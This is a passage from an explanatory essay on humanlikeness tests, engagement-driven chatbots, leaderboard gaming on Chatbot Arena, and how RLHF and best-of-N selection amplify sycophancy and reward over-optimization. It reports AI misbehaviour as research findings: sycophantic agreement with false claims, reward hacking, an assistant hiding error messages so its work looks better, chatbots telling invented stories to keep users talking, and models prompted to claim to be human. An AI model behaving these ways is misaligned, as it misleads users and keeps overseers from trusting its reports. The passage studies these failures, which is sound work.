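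In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave other programs 557 of the same transcripts, all from longer games, and asked them to pick out the human. The original judges had been right in 69 per cent of these games when the model had no persona and in 40 per cent when it had one. Of the language models that read the finished transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96 per cent of games without a persona and 59 per cent with one, and GPT-5.5 in 93 and 58 per cent.

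GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89 per cent of the time, and the persona made no real difference to its accuracy. So the models' writing was still measurably different from people's. The persona had changed the features that human judges and language models pay attention to, but not those GPTZero detects. GPTZero was right about ELIZA in only 59 per cent of games, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right about it every time.

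### Rudeness, spelling and slang in other tests

The Loebner transcripts contain only a handful of cases of rudeness, whereas an online game from 2023 supplies hundreds of thousands. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner and then guessed whether it was a person or a program. They guessed correctly 73 per cent of the time when the partner was a person and 60 per cent when it was a program.

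The company behind the game, AI21 Labs, gave its language models many personas. One was Maria, a witty 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes, never used capital letters, was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions. The programs also typed at a human pace. Some left the chat if the other player offended them, which was an effective way to avoid more questions because it looked like hurt feelings.

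Several cues misled the players:

- When a player's chat with a program included a comment about spelling, the player identified the program 55 per cent of the time. Many had assumed that only people make such errors.
- Players identified programs that used vulgar language only 52 per cent of the time.
- People who were rude themselves were easier to recognise. Their partners correctly took them for human in 87 per cent of chats, against 69 per cent for people who were extremely polite.
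- If a program's message made no sense at all, players often decided that it came from a person pretending to be a bot.

These figures make it more plausible that bad temper helped Charles Platt seem human in 1994. But they are correlations, since nobody assigned players to be rude, and people who swear at strangers may also type differently in other ways. The difference was also fairly small for programs, with vulgar ones scoring about eight points above the average.

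A Finnish experiment from May 2026 is a clearer example of a cue that no longer works. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. Judges sent each question to both a person and the model and compared the answers. They could continue for as long as they liked, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

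In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times (47 per cent), wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. The individual answers are more informative. Judges gave colloquial language as a reason for thinking an answer was human 23 times, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided the other six. In one example, a judge chose the answer with a missing comma and a Finnish equivalent of "gonna", but the person had written the other answer, which recommended buying Bitcoin at 18.

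The model wrote its own prompt after Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment and asked it for a suitable one. This is interesting because Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that language models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. The prompt told the model to aim to be credible rather than intelligent or helpful, to write briefly and imperfectly, and to claim to be human if asked. It also allowed the model to be evasive, forget details and use some humour or sarcasm. Whalen, Weintraub and Hutchens had arrived at much the same list. By 2026 a model could produce such a list on request, although its training data may well have included accounts of earlier Turing tests.

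The prompt also listed habits to avoid, among them "continual friendly validation", which a suspicious judge would count against the model.

Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction of their own, to match the length of the human's answer. This removed a cue that might have exposed the model. They don't know how much the instruction affected the result.

Two other tests from 2026 are too small to settle much, but they change the task in useful ways. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four. After each chat, everyone, including the models, judged who was human. Some models sometimes passed as human. A weak participant is harder to spot in a group because the others keep the conversation going.

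In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder task, imitating one particular person. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on that author's friends and colleagues. In seven of ten rounds, judges picked the system over a friend who was also imitating the author, and in 13 of 20 rounds they picked the real author over the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

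The rules helped the impersonators. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask obvious questions, such as what they had given the author for a birthday. The Loebner committee had protected its programs with similar rules in 1991.

### Training a model to seem human

A prompt affects a model only while it is in use. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, built humanlikeness into the model itself, using cues from Jones and Bergen's transcripts. Their method has four stages:

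1. GPT-5 read 557 pairs of conversations, guessed which partner was human and gave its reasons. It was right 65 per cent of the time. Software grouped its 2,735 reasons, and a language model condensed them into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."
2. GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each statement. A simple statistical model learned how much weight each rating should have in telling people from programs. Hasan and colleagues kept the 16 statements with the largest weights.
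3. Eight language models played invented patients talking to a doctor, and GPT-5 rated the results on the 16 statements. This produced 7,175 pairs of conversations in which one scored clearly higher than the other.
4. Seven smaller models trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization.

The score is a weighted sum:

humanlikeness = (weight 1 × rating 1) + … + (weight 16 × rating 16) + a constant

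Brief, casual replies have by far the largest weight, 1.37. One more point for brevity roughly quadruples the odds that a conversation counts as human. Small typing errors have a weight of 0.71, which doubles the odds, and lowercase writing has 0.47. Because typing errors like Weintraub's were now scored, a training algorithm could increase them.

Some weights are negative, which is strange for a list of human traits. Natural, idiomatic phrasing, playful humour, slang, emojis and good follow-up questions all lower a partner's score. One likely reason is that the program played the slangy teenager in about half of Jones and Bergen's games, so heavy slang may have become a sign of the program. The statements also overlap, which makes any single weight hard to interpret. Either way, the score describes how people differed from those particular programs in that game.

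To test the training, Hasan and colleagues had 69 people play a doctor and talk to two chatbots side by side. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, a freely available model, won 62 per cent of its comparisons, counting ties and partial preferences. The untrained version won 54 per cent and GPT-4o-mini won 34 per cent. The trained version's eight-point lead over the untrained one is modest and rests on little more than 200 comparisons per model. The test also had no human partners, so it shows only that the trained model seemed more human than other programs. A program could win the Loebner Prize on the same basis.

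The training changed brevity, the trait with the largest weight, more than any other trait. The model's conversations also became more alike in their ratings for brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and giving personal details. Real people vary on these traits, so a model can match the typical person more closely while its conversations as a group look less like those of many different people.

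Scores on two tests of emotional intelligence mostly held steady, and some of the smaller models improved. Hasan and colleagues didn't test whether the models remained accurate or honest, and they say their evaluation leaves out many behaviours relevant to safety. They also warn that the method could train models for impersonation and manipulation, and that nothing directly prevents this. The best of their trained models are free to download.

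## Contests scored by liking instead of humanlikeness

A Loebner judge could enjoy a conversation and still decide that the partner was a program. In the Alexa Prize, people rate only how much they liked a conversation, and on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, they choose only which answer they prefer. Both groups know they are dealing with machines. A program gains nothing there by faking typing errors, but it does gain by pleasing people, who have little reason to be suspicious when it does.

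### The Alexa Prize

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016, asking university teams for programs that could chat about popular topics for 20 minutes. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conversational AI* that Amazon decided against a Turing test because it wanted users to have the best conversation they could rather than spend it trying to expose the machine.

A user said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Amazon speaker, which connected them at random to one of the entrants without naming it. The user could stop at any time, and the speaker then asked for a rating of one to five stars. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) gives the wording as "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" So many people answered with fractions, such as three and a half, that Amazon changed the system to accept them. In 2017, two of the three finalists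 qualified on these ratings alone, and Amazon chose the third.

Answers to the question don't measure whether what the program said was true. Amazon's analysts checked that separately, and during the 2017 semifinals they marked between 21 and 29 per cent of replies as incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. Ram and colleagues found that designing the conversational experience took the least effort and raised ratings the most. Teams that concentrated on the science and neglected the experience did not rank first. But users also rewarded substance, since the teams that worked most on language understanding and knowledge made the fewest errors and earned high ratings.

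More than a thousand Amazon employees also judged the entrants. They ranked them in almost the same order as the public did (a correlation of 0.93) but gave ratings about 20 per cent lower. The employees weren't necessarily stricter, because Amazon had asked them a different question from the public's, about how coherent and engaging the conversation was.

### Steering, personas and questions

Many of the Loebner builders' evasions reappeared in the Alexa Prize. SlugBot, a 2018 semifinalist from the University of California, Santa Cruz, switched to trivia or a game when it had no good reply. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) includes a conversation in which a user asked for Pablo Casals's most famous cello work. The speech recogniser output "public songs", and SlugBot said it loved all kinds of music, spent hours listening to it every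 week, and would be happy to talk about it more. In another conversation, a user tired of dinosaurs said "let's talk about ourselves", and SlugBot asked whether they would rather face a T. rex or a brontosaurus.

SlugBot's conversations with the public lasted 3.6 minutes on average. In a separate laboratory test with 16 surveys, people enjoyed the stories and games, which also made the program seem more intelligent. They liked its general chat less and felt that it controlled the conversation too much, though Kevin Warwick had thought that directing the conversation helped a program seem human.

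Steering worked better when it followed the user's interests. SlugBot's successor, Athena, chose new topics partly based on what it had learned about the user. *Athena 2.0* (2021) reports that these conversations got higher ratings than ones where fixed rules chose the topics, and lasted about 38 turns instead of 35. The comparison left out conversations shorter than six turns.

Some teams also gave their programs a human life, even though users knew it was invented. Emory University's Emora was a student with a dog and friends. In a sample conversation in *Emora* (Finch, Finch and colleagues, 2020), which was based on real ones, the user mentions online courses and Emora later says that it is a student too. The team wanted the persona to make Emora feel like a caring friend. Athena's builders were more careful, because users were quick to point out that the program didn't eat or go outside.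 When users talked about food, Athena said it could only eat electricity.

Finch and colleagues ran a controlled test of one part of their approach. For three days in April 2020, half of Emora's users heard an opening about coronavirus facts and figures, and the other half heard one about how the pandemic was affecting them. The first group gave an average of 3.59 stars and the second 3.73. The difference was significant only by a loose standard (p < 0.10), so it is weak evidence that people prefer to talk about themselves.

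The evidence on asking questions looks stronger at first. In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) gave three quarters of Athena's users playful "would you rather" questions and compared their ratings with those of the quarter who got none. They counted only conversations of more than six exchanges.

| Conversations counted in the group with questions | Their average rating | Average rating without questions |
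|---|---|---|
| All | 3.71 | 3.78 |
| At least one question asked | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| At least two | 4.27 | 3.78 |
| At least three | 4.38 | 3.78 |

Bowden and Walker conclude that the questions improved both ratings and conversation length. But only the first row compares the groups as randomly assigned, and it shows no benefit. Athena asked at most one such question per topic, so users could hear a second question only if they stayed for a second topic, which people who were already enjoying themselves were more likely to do. A longer trial with open-ended hypothetical questions also showed no benefit, with ratings of 3.70 with the questions and 3.72 without.

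Users disagreed about being asked questions. When Athena asked how it could be more interesting, several people told it to ask more personal questions. But *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) lists "you ask a lot of questions" among typical complaints.

Walker and colleagues also expected people to rate longer conversations higher. In about 32,000 rated conversations with Athena, the correlation was only 0.134, so length accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), on a program from the 2017 contest, had found no simple measure that tracked ratings better than the number of turns. A team that trained its program to prolong conversations would therefore have been optimizing something only loosely related to how much people said they liked it. Only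 about one user in five left a rating.

### Chai's chatbots selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its staff and collaborators used what people did in the app as a sign of approval. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method:

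1. They took GPT-J, a freely available language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels. Ordinary dialogue had made it bland.
2. They trained a small reward model on records of past conversations to predict whether a user would keep writing after a given reply.
3. For each new message, the chatbot drafted four replies. The reward model scored them and the app sent the one with the highest score.

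The chatbot didn't change in the third step, so this is selection, not reinforcement learning. Selection still favours replies the reward model has learned to score highly, and conversations grew by about a further 14 per cent when the chatbot drafted 16 replies instead of four.

In the training data, a reply counted as good if the user kept writing and as bad if the conversation soon ended. So a reply that led to a contented goodbye counted as bad. The made-up story about being lonely, told to keep a user from leaving, would have counted as good if it worked.

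Using 12 million examples, Irvine and colleagues made conversations 51 per cent longer than they were without a reward model. Their summary claims up to 70 per cent, but the largest increase in their results is 54 per cent, with a different version of the chatbot. They also tried a second signal, the button that asks for a different reply, and followed groups of new users for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in the share of users active on day 30 |
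|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest users. Conversation length and user retention are evidently distinct, though a company might call both "engagement".

Star ratings were a much weaker guide. Reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by between 1 and 10 per cent. Users had given the maximum four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones. The comparison is also somewhat biased against star ratings, because it measures success by conversation length, and one of the other signals was defined by whether the conversation continued.

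Loebner builders had slowed their programs down to make them seem human, but on Chai, adding one second to the wait for a reply shortened conversations by 3 per cent. The experiments measured success only by use or approval, so they can't show whether the longer conversations did anyone any good.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Chatbot Arena asks people to compare answers instead of rating them one at a time. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the site, which they launched in April 2023:

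1. A visitor types any request they like.
2. The site sends it to two language models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
3. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". They can also continue the conversation before deciding.
4. The site reveals which models wrote the answers.
5. The operators fit a rating to each model so that the gap between two ratings matches how often one model beats the other. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

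By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. Developers and journalists came to treat the ranking as a standard measure of which model was best.

An Arena comparison is much shorter than a Loebner conversation. Visitors sent an average of 1.3 messages before voting, so most votes were based on a single exchange. In 1995, judges exposed weak programs by asking about the previous reply, which Arena visitors can also do but rarely try. Visitors also choose their own questions and often can't tell whether an answer is right. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness has to judge by how well informed the answer seems. However, Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so appearances weren't the only influence.

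### Votes won by style

In August 2024 the Arena's operators published a correction for style in a post called *Does Style Matter?* They changed the rating calculation to include differences between the competing answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. This let them estimate how much these features contributed to a win, and what each model's rating would be if both answers had the same length and formatting.

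Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Evidently, some people had voted for answers because they were long and neatly laid out.

The correction can't show how many of those votes were mistakes. A longer answer may be better because it covers more, and then the correction removes some real quality. It also doesn't adjust for features of style it doesn't measure, such as warmth, jokes or praise for the question.

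In a much-publicised case of tuning for style, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on the Arena. An experimental version that the public couldn't download had earned that place. Meta's small print described this version as optimised for conversation, and it wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised for human preference, and they published more than 2,000 of its contests. When they added the version Meta had released to the public, it entered at about 32nd place.

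The two versions of Meta's model ranked thirty places apart, which is a large gap. The name couldn't have influenced voters, because they saw it only after voting. Meta didn't publish exactly how the versions differed, so differences other than manner may explain some of the gap.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they declared this interest.

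Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

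Real versions also differ from each other, so the company learns which one voters prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had seemed about equally good in their own tests, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their simulations of bigger searches are less useful, because the researchers report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta had gained.

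A company whose models appear more often on the Arena also sees more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received less than a third. This matters because people repeat themselves, as Richard Wallace had found with A.L.I.C.E.'s visitors. Of the requests made in December 2024, 7 per cent came up again word for word in January.

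To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. They then compared each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena requests with those of a model from Meta. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons, and the copy trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. The second copy did slightly worse than the first on a general knowledge test (65.9 against 66.5 per cent). These results are what one would expect from training for a particular contest, although a language model, rather than the public, judged the comparisons with Meta's model.

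The Arena's operators denied treating anyone unfairly. They said they tried to meet every developer's request for testing, and that a developer who asked for fewer tests had made a different choice. This answers the complaint about favouritism better than the statistical one, because the best of 27 scores is too high on average even if every company has the same chance to choose. Collecting fresh votes on the published version would remove the part of the score that came from luck, but the company would still have picked the version that voters liked most.

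### Whether the voters learn

Far more people have judged language models on Arena than ever judged programs for the Loebner Prize, and some have returned for months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used Arena votes to study whether voters' standards changed. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout, so any change in voting had to come from the voters, their requests or the site.

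The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17 per cent. It rose in each of fourteen pairs that met often in both years, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent across them. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues allowed for the difficulty and language of the requests and for changes to the site's design, and when they followed individual voters, identified by network address. People who first voted in 2024 were also more likely to reject both answers on their first vote than people who had started in 2023.

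The models on the site improved quickly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6 per cent) as at the beginning (19.4 per cent), because they had come to expect more.

So voters became harder to satisfy, but there is no sign they became better at choosing. When they picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. This is a limited test, because Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model from the votes themselves. If voters had favoured long or flattering answers all along, the models that wrote them would have counted as stronger. We also can't tell from the votes whether people had raised their standards or were reading more carefully and noticing more faults.

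Arena gives its voters little help in learning to choose. They find out which company's model wrote each answer but not whether the answer was correct, whereas a Loebner judge could find out afterwards which partner had been human.

The rising standard also matters for training, because a rater who marks an answer as acceptable one year might reject the same answer the next. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift from one model's results by measuring the drift on other unchanged models judged in the same months. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) describes a similar comparison at Amazon in 2018. Amazon sent a small share of users to the previous year's winner, updated with current information, and all the new finalists scored higher. This was better evidence of progress than comparing the 2017 and 2018 ratings.

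In 2025, after the period Chen and colleagues studied, the Arena's operators turned the academic project into a company, LMArena, and made the style-corrected ranking the default. The Arena was still central to comparisons between models in May 2026, when Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) examined how easily such rankings change in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. Reversing three carefully chosen votes in an older set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to put a different model first. The leading models were nearly level, so first place meant very little. Reversing votes at random hardly changed the overall order.

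## How training on ratings enlarges a bias in the judges

Votes on Chatbot Arena rank existing models. When developers train a model on votes like these, a mild preference among the voters can become a strong habit in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a false belief the user has expressed, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour a researcher can count.

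### From choices to scores

Raters choose between answers, but the training algorithm needs a number for each answer. Reward models usually get one from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score and that only the difference between two scores matters:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

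Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 0.5 wins 62 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88 per cent. Developers train a reward model by finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely under this formula. The score the model gives an answer is called the answer's reward.

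### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer, and the base policy is the one it has before this training. If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would be:

chance of an answer after training = chance under the base policy × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

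β (beta) is the optimization pressure, or how hard the training pushes towards high scores. At β = 0, the policy doesn't change. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the frequency of a behaviour then changes as follows:

change in frequency = covariance of the behaviour with exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

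The covariance, calculated over the base policy's answers, is positive if answers that show the behaviour have larger exponential weights, on average, than those that don't. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

For example, suppose the base model agrees with a user's false claim 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 62 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers get the same reward and all correcting answers get the same lower reward. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.5). The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. They rise to 0.71 at β = 1, a 41 per cent chance of agreement, and to 3.2 at β = 4, a 76 per cent chance.

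| Optimization pressure | Agreement if raters prefer it by 0.5 | Agreement if raters prefer correction by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 41% | 21% |
| β = 2 | 54% | 14% |
| β = 4 | 76% | 5% |
| β = 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

The raters chose the correction over agreement in 38 per cent of comparisons. At β = 4 the model offers a correction less often than that, and at β = 10 it does so only about 2 per cent of the time. Training moves the model towards the answer the raters usually prefer, and more pressure moves it further. If the raters usually preferred the correction, the same training would make the model more truthful.

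The result also depends on how often the base model agreed with the false claim before training. A model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach about 7 per cent at β = 4, and one that never agreed would stay at zero. In this idealized picture, training can only change how often a model gives answers it already sometimes gives.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection applies the same kind of pressure without changing the model. The chatbot writes N drafts, and the reward model picks the one the user sees. Chai's chatbots used four drafts.

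In the example, if every agreeing answer scores higher than every correcting one, the user sees a correction only when all N drafts are corrections. The chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51 per cent with two drafts, 76 per cent with four and more than 99 per cent with 16. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because selection uses only the order of the scores. In practice the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, so the chance of agreement rises more slowly as drafts are added.

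Shapira and colleagues give the general rule:

change in frequency = N × covariance of the behaviour with rank^(N−1)

An answer's rank is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than it. With four drafts, an answer with a rank of 0.5 has a weight of 0.5³, or 0.125, while the highest-scoring answer has a weight of 1. As the number of drafts grows, almost all the weight goes to answers near the top.

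Average rewards can therefore be misleading. If agreeing answers have the higher average reward, weak pressure makes a model agree more, but under strong pressure a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95 per cent of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5 per cent, which are unusually tactful, have a reward of 3. Agreement rises from 30 to 37 per cent at β = 1, but falls to 13 per cent at β = 2 because most answers are then tactful corrections.

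Even when raters usually prefer agreement, agreeing answers can have a lower average reward than corrections. If nine tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 65 per cent of the time, and the rest are so grovelling that they win only once in a thousand comparisons, agreement wins 58.5 per cent of the time overall. But the reward model has to score the grovelling answers extremely low to match how rarely they win, and those scores pull the average for agreement below that for correction.

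### How often rewards favour agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which the user had added a mistaken guess. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

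The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" instead of suggesting an answer.

The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicted how selecting answers by reward would change agreement with the user. They drew N answers to each prompt from a different language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward was tilted towards agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

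The test's result was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers. The test is still informative, because the tilt was measured on one model's answers and correctly predicted the effect on another's. The comparison before and after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because it covers only one pair of models.

The average reward was higher for the correction on 60 to 70 per cent of prompts, so these reward models favoured accuracy more often than not. Some of the apparent bias towards agreement may also have another cause, because the instructions to support the user probably made the answers warmer and more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone.

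The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has limited data and stops before the optimum. The link from raters' choices to rewards also depends on people choosing as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, but they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with inconsistent preferences in which raters favour agreement on average but the fitted rewards favour correction. They can show that the link holds only if the raters' bias is large compared with the formula's error.

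### Over-optimized reward models

In the example, the reward model predicted the ratings perfectly, and the problem came from the raters. Reward models also make mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when training exploits those mistakes.

Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements the researchers needed, so they replaced the raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its judgments of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model to score well on a smaller reward model and tracked its scores from both reward models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

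For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the base policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 drafts per request, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model learned almost nothing.

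Random error alone wouldn't normally make the gold score fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus ordinary random noise, selection would sometimes favor answers that scored well by luck, but the gold score would still rise. A fall requires either some enormous errors or a systematic one, such as overrating a particular kind of answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for a pattern of enormous errors in reward models and didn't find it, so systematic error is the more likely explanation.

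Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere, but also cases where it doesn't happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N selection to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They show that true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward model that adds the same amount to every score, an error that is harmless because the answers stay in the right order.

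In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much pressure a given number of comparisons can support. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger reward model standing in for people. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their formula, 500 times as much data raises that gain by only about 40 per cent. They didn't test this with human raters or by training a language model.

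The gold model stood in for the raters and its score fell, so developers can detect this kind of over-optimization by asking raters again. They can then train a new reward model on the new ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeating this slows over-optimization but helps less each time. New ratings don't help with a bias the raters themselves have. If raters like agreement, they will rate the more agreeable model highly.

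### Contests and training compared

Loebner builders intended to deceive the judges, while developers who collect ratings generally don't want a sycophantic model. The amplification theorem doesn't depend on anyone's intent, so training can enlarge a bias even when nobody means to deceive. Intent does matter once somebody notices a trick, because a developer has a reason to remove a dodge that a builder would have kept for the votes it won. Builders could also invent tactics, as Thomas Whalen did with his night cleaner, whereas RLHF mainly increases what a model already does. That difference offers little protection in practice, because models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery and evasion.

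If suspicion led a contest judge to count agreement against a partner, the reward gap for agreement was negative, and selection would have made programs less agreeable. This fits the contest record, in which flattery rarely seemed to win. Raters don't have this reason to distrust agreement, though they may still watch for factual errors, especially if their instructions ask them to check.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people often favour an answer because it matches what they already believe. If so, the bias should be strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, as users of thumbs-up buttons do. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

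Loebner judges tried to tell chatbots from people, whereas raters are supposed to judge the quality of an answer. A contest tactic therefore carries over to ratings only if it also works on people judging quality. Dodging a question is one such tactic, because it hides a chatbot's ignorance as well as the fact that it is a machine.

Raters also often see only part of the work they judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages. If raters assume that no message means no error, they will rate an assistant that hides a failure above one that shows it. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings produces a model that makes its work look better than it is, spends effort on impressing the rater, or both.

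Some ratings may hardly express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. In their analysis of two sets of ratings, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Training is much better than a contest at finding a small bias because it uses many more verdicts. A 62 per cent preference measured with ten verdicts has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so a builder in 1991 could not have distinguished it from chance. With 10,000 verdicts, the margin is about one point. More verdicts reduce random error but not a bias that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that measuring agreement between raters, a common quality check, can't detect a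 bias caused by their shared working conditions.

Finally, only the judges' ranking counted towards the Loebner Prize, while developers combine ratings with other signals. Suppose a fact checker adds one point to the reward of every correct answer in the worked example. The gap of 0.5 in favour of agreement becomes a gap of 0.5 against it, and at β = 4 the model agrees with the false claim 5 per cent of the time instead of 76 per cent. Developers can also subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues propose.

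Replacing the raters with a language model is less certain to help. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to make them more sycophantic, then asked people and three commercial language models to choose between the versions. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the language models chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

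### What to expect from trained models

Together, the contest record and the theorem suggest four predictions about models trained on ratings. Each depends on a preference that researchers can measure in raters or reward models before any training takes place:

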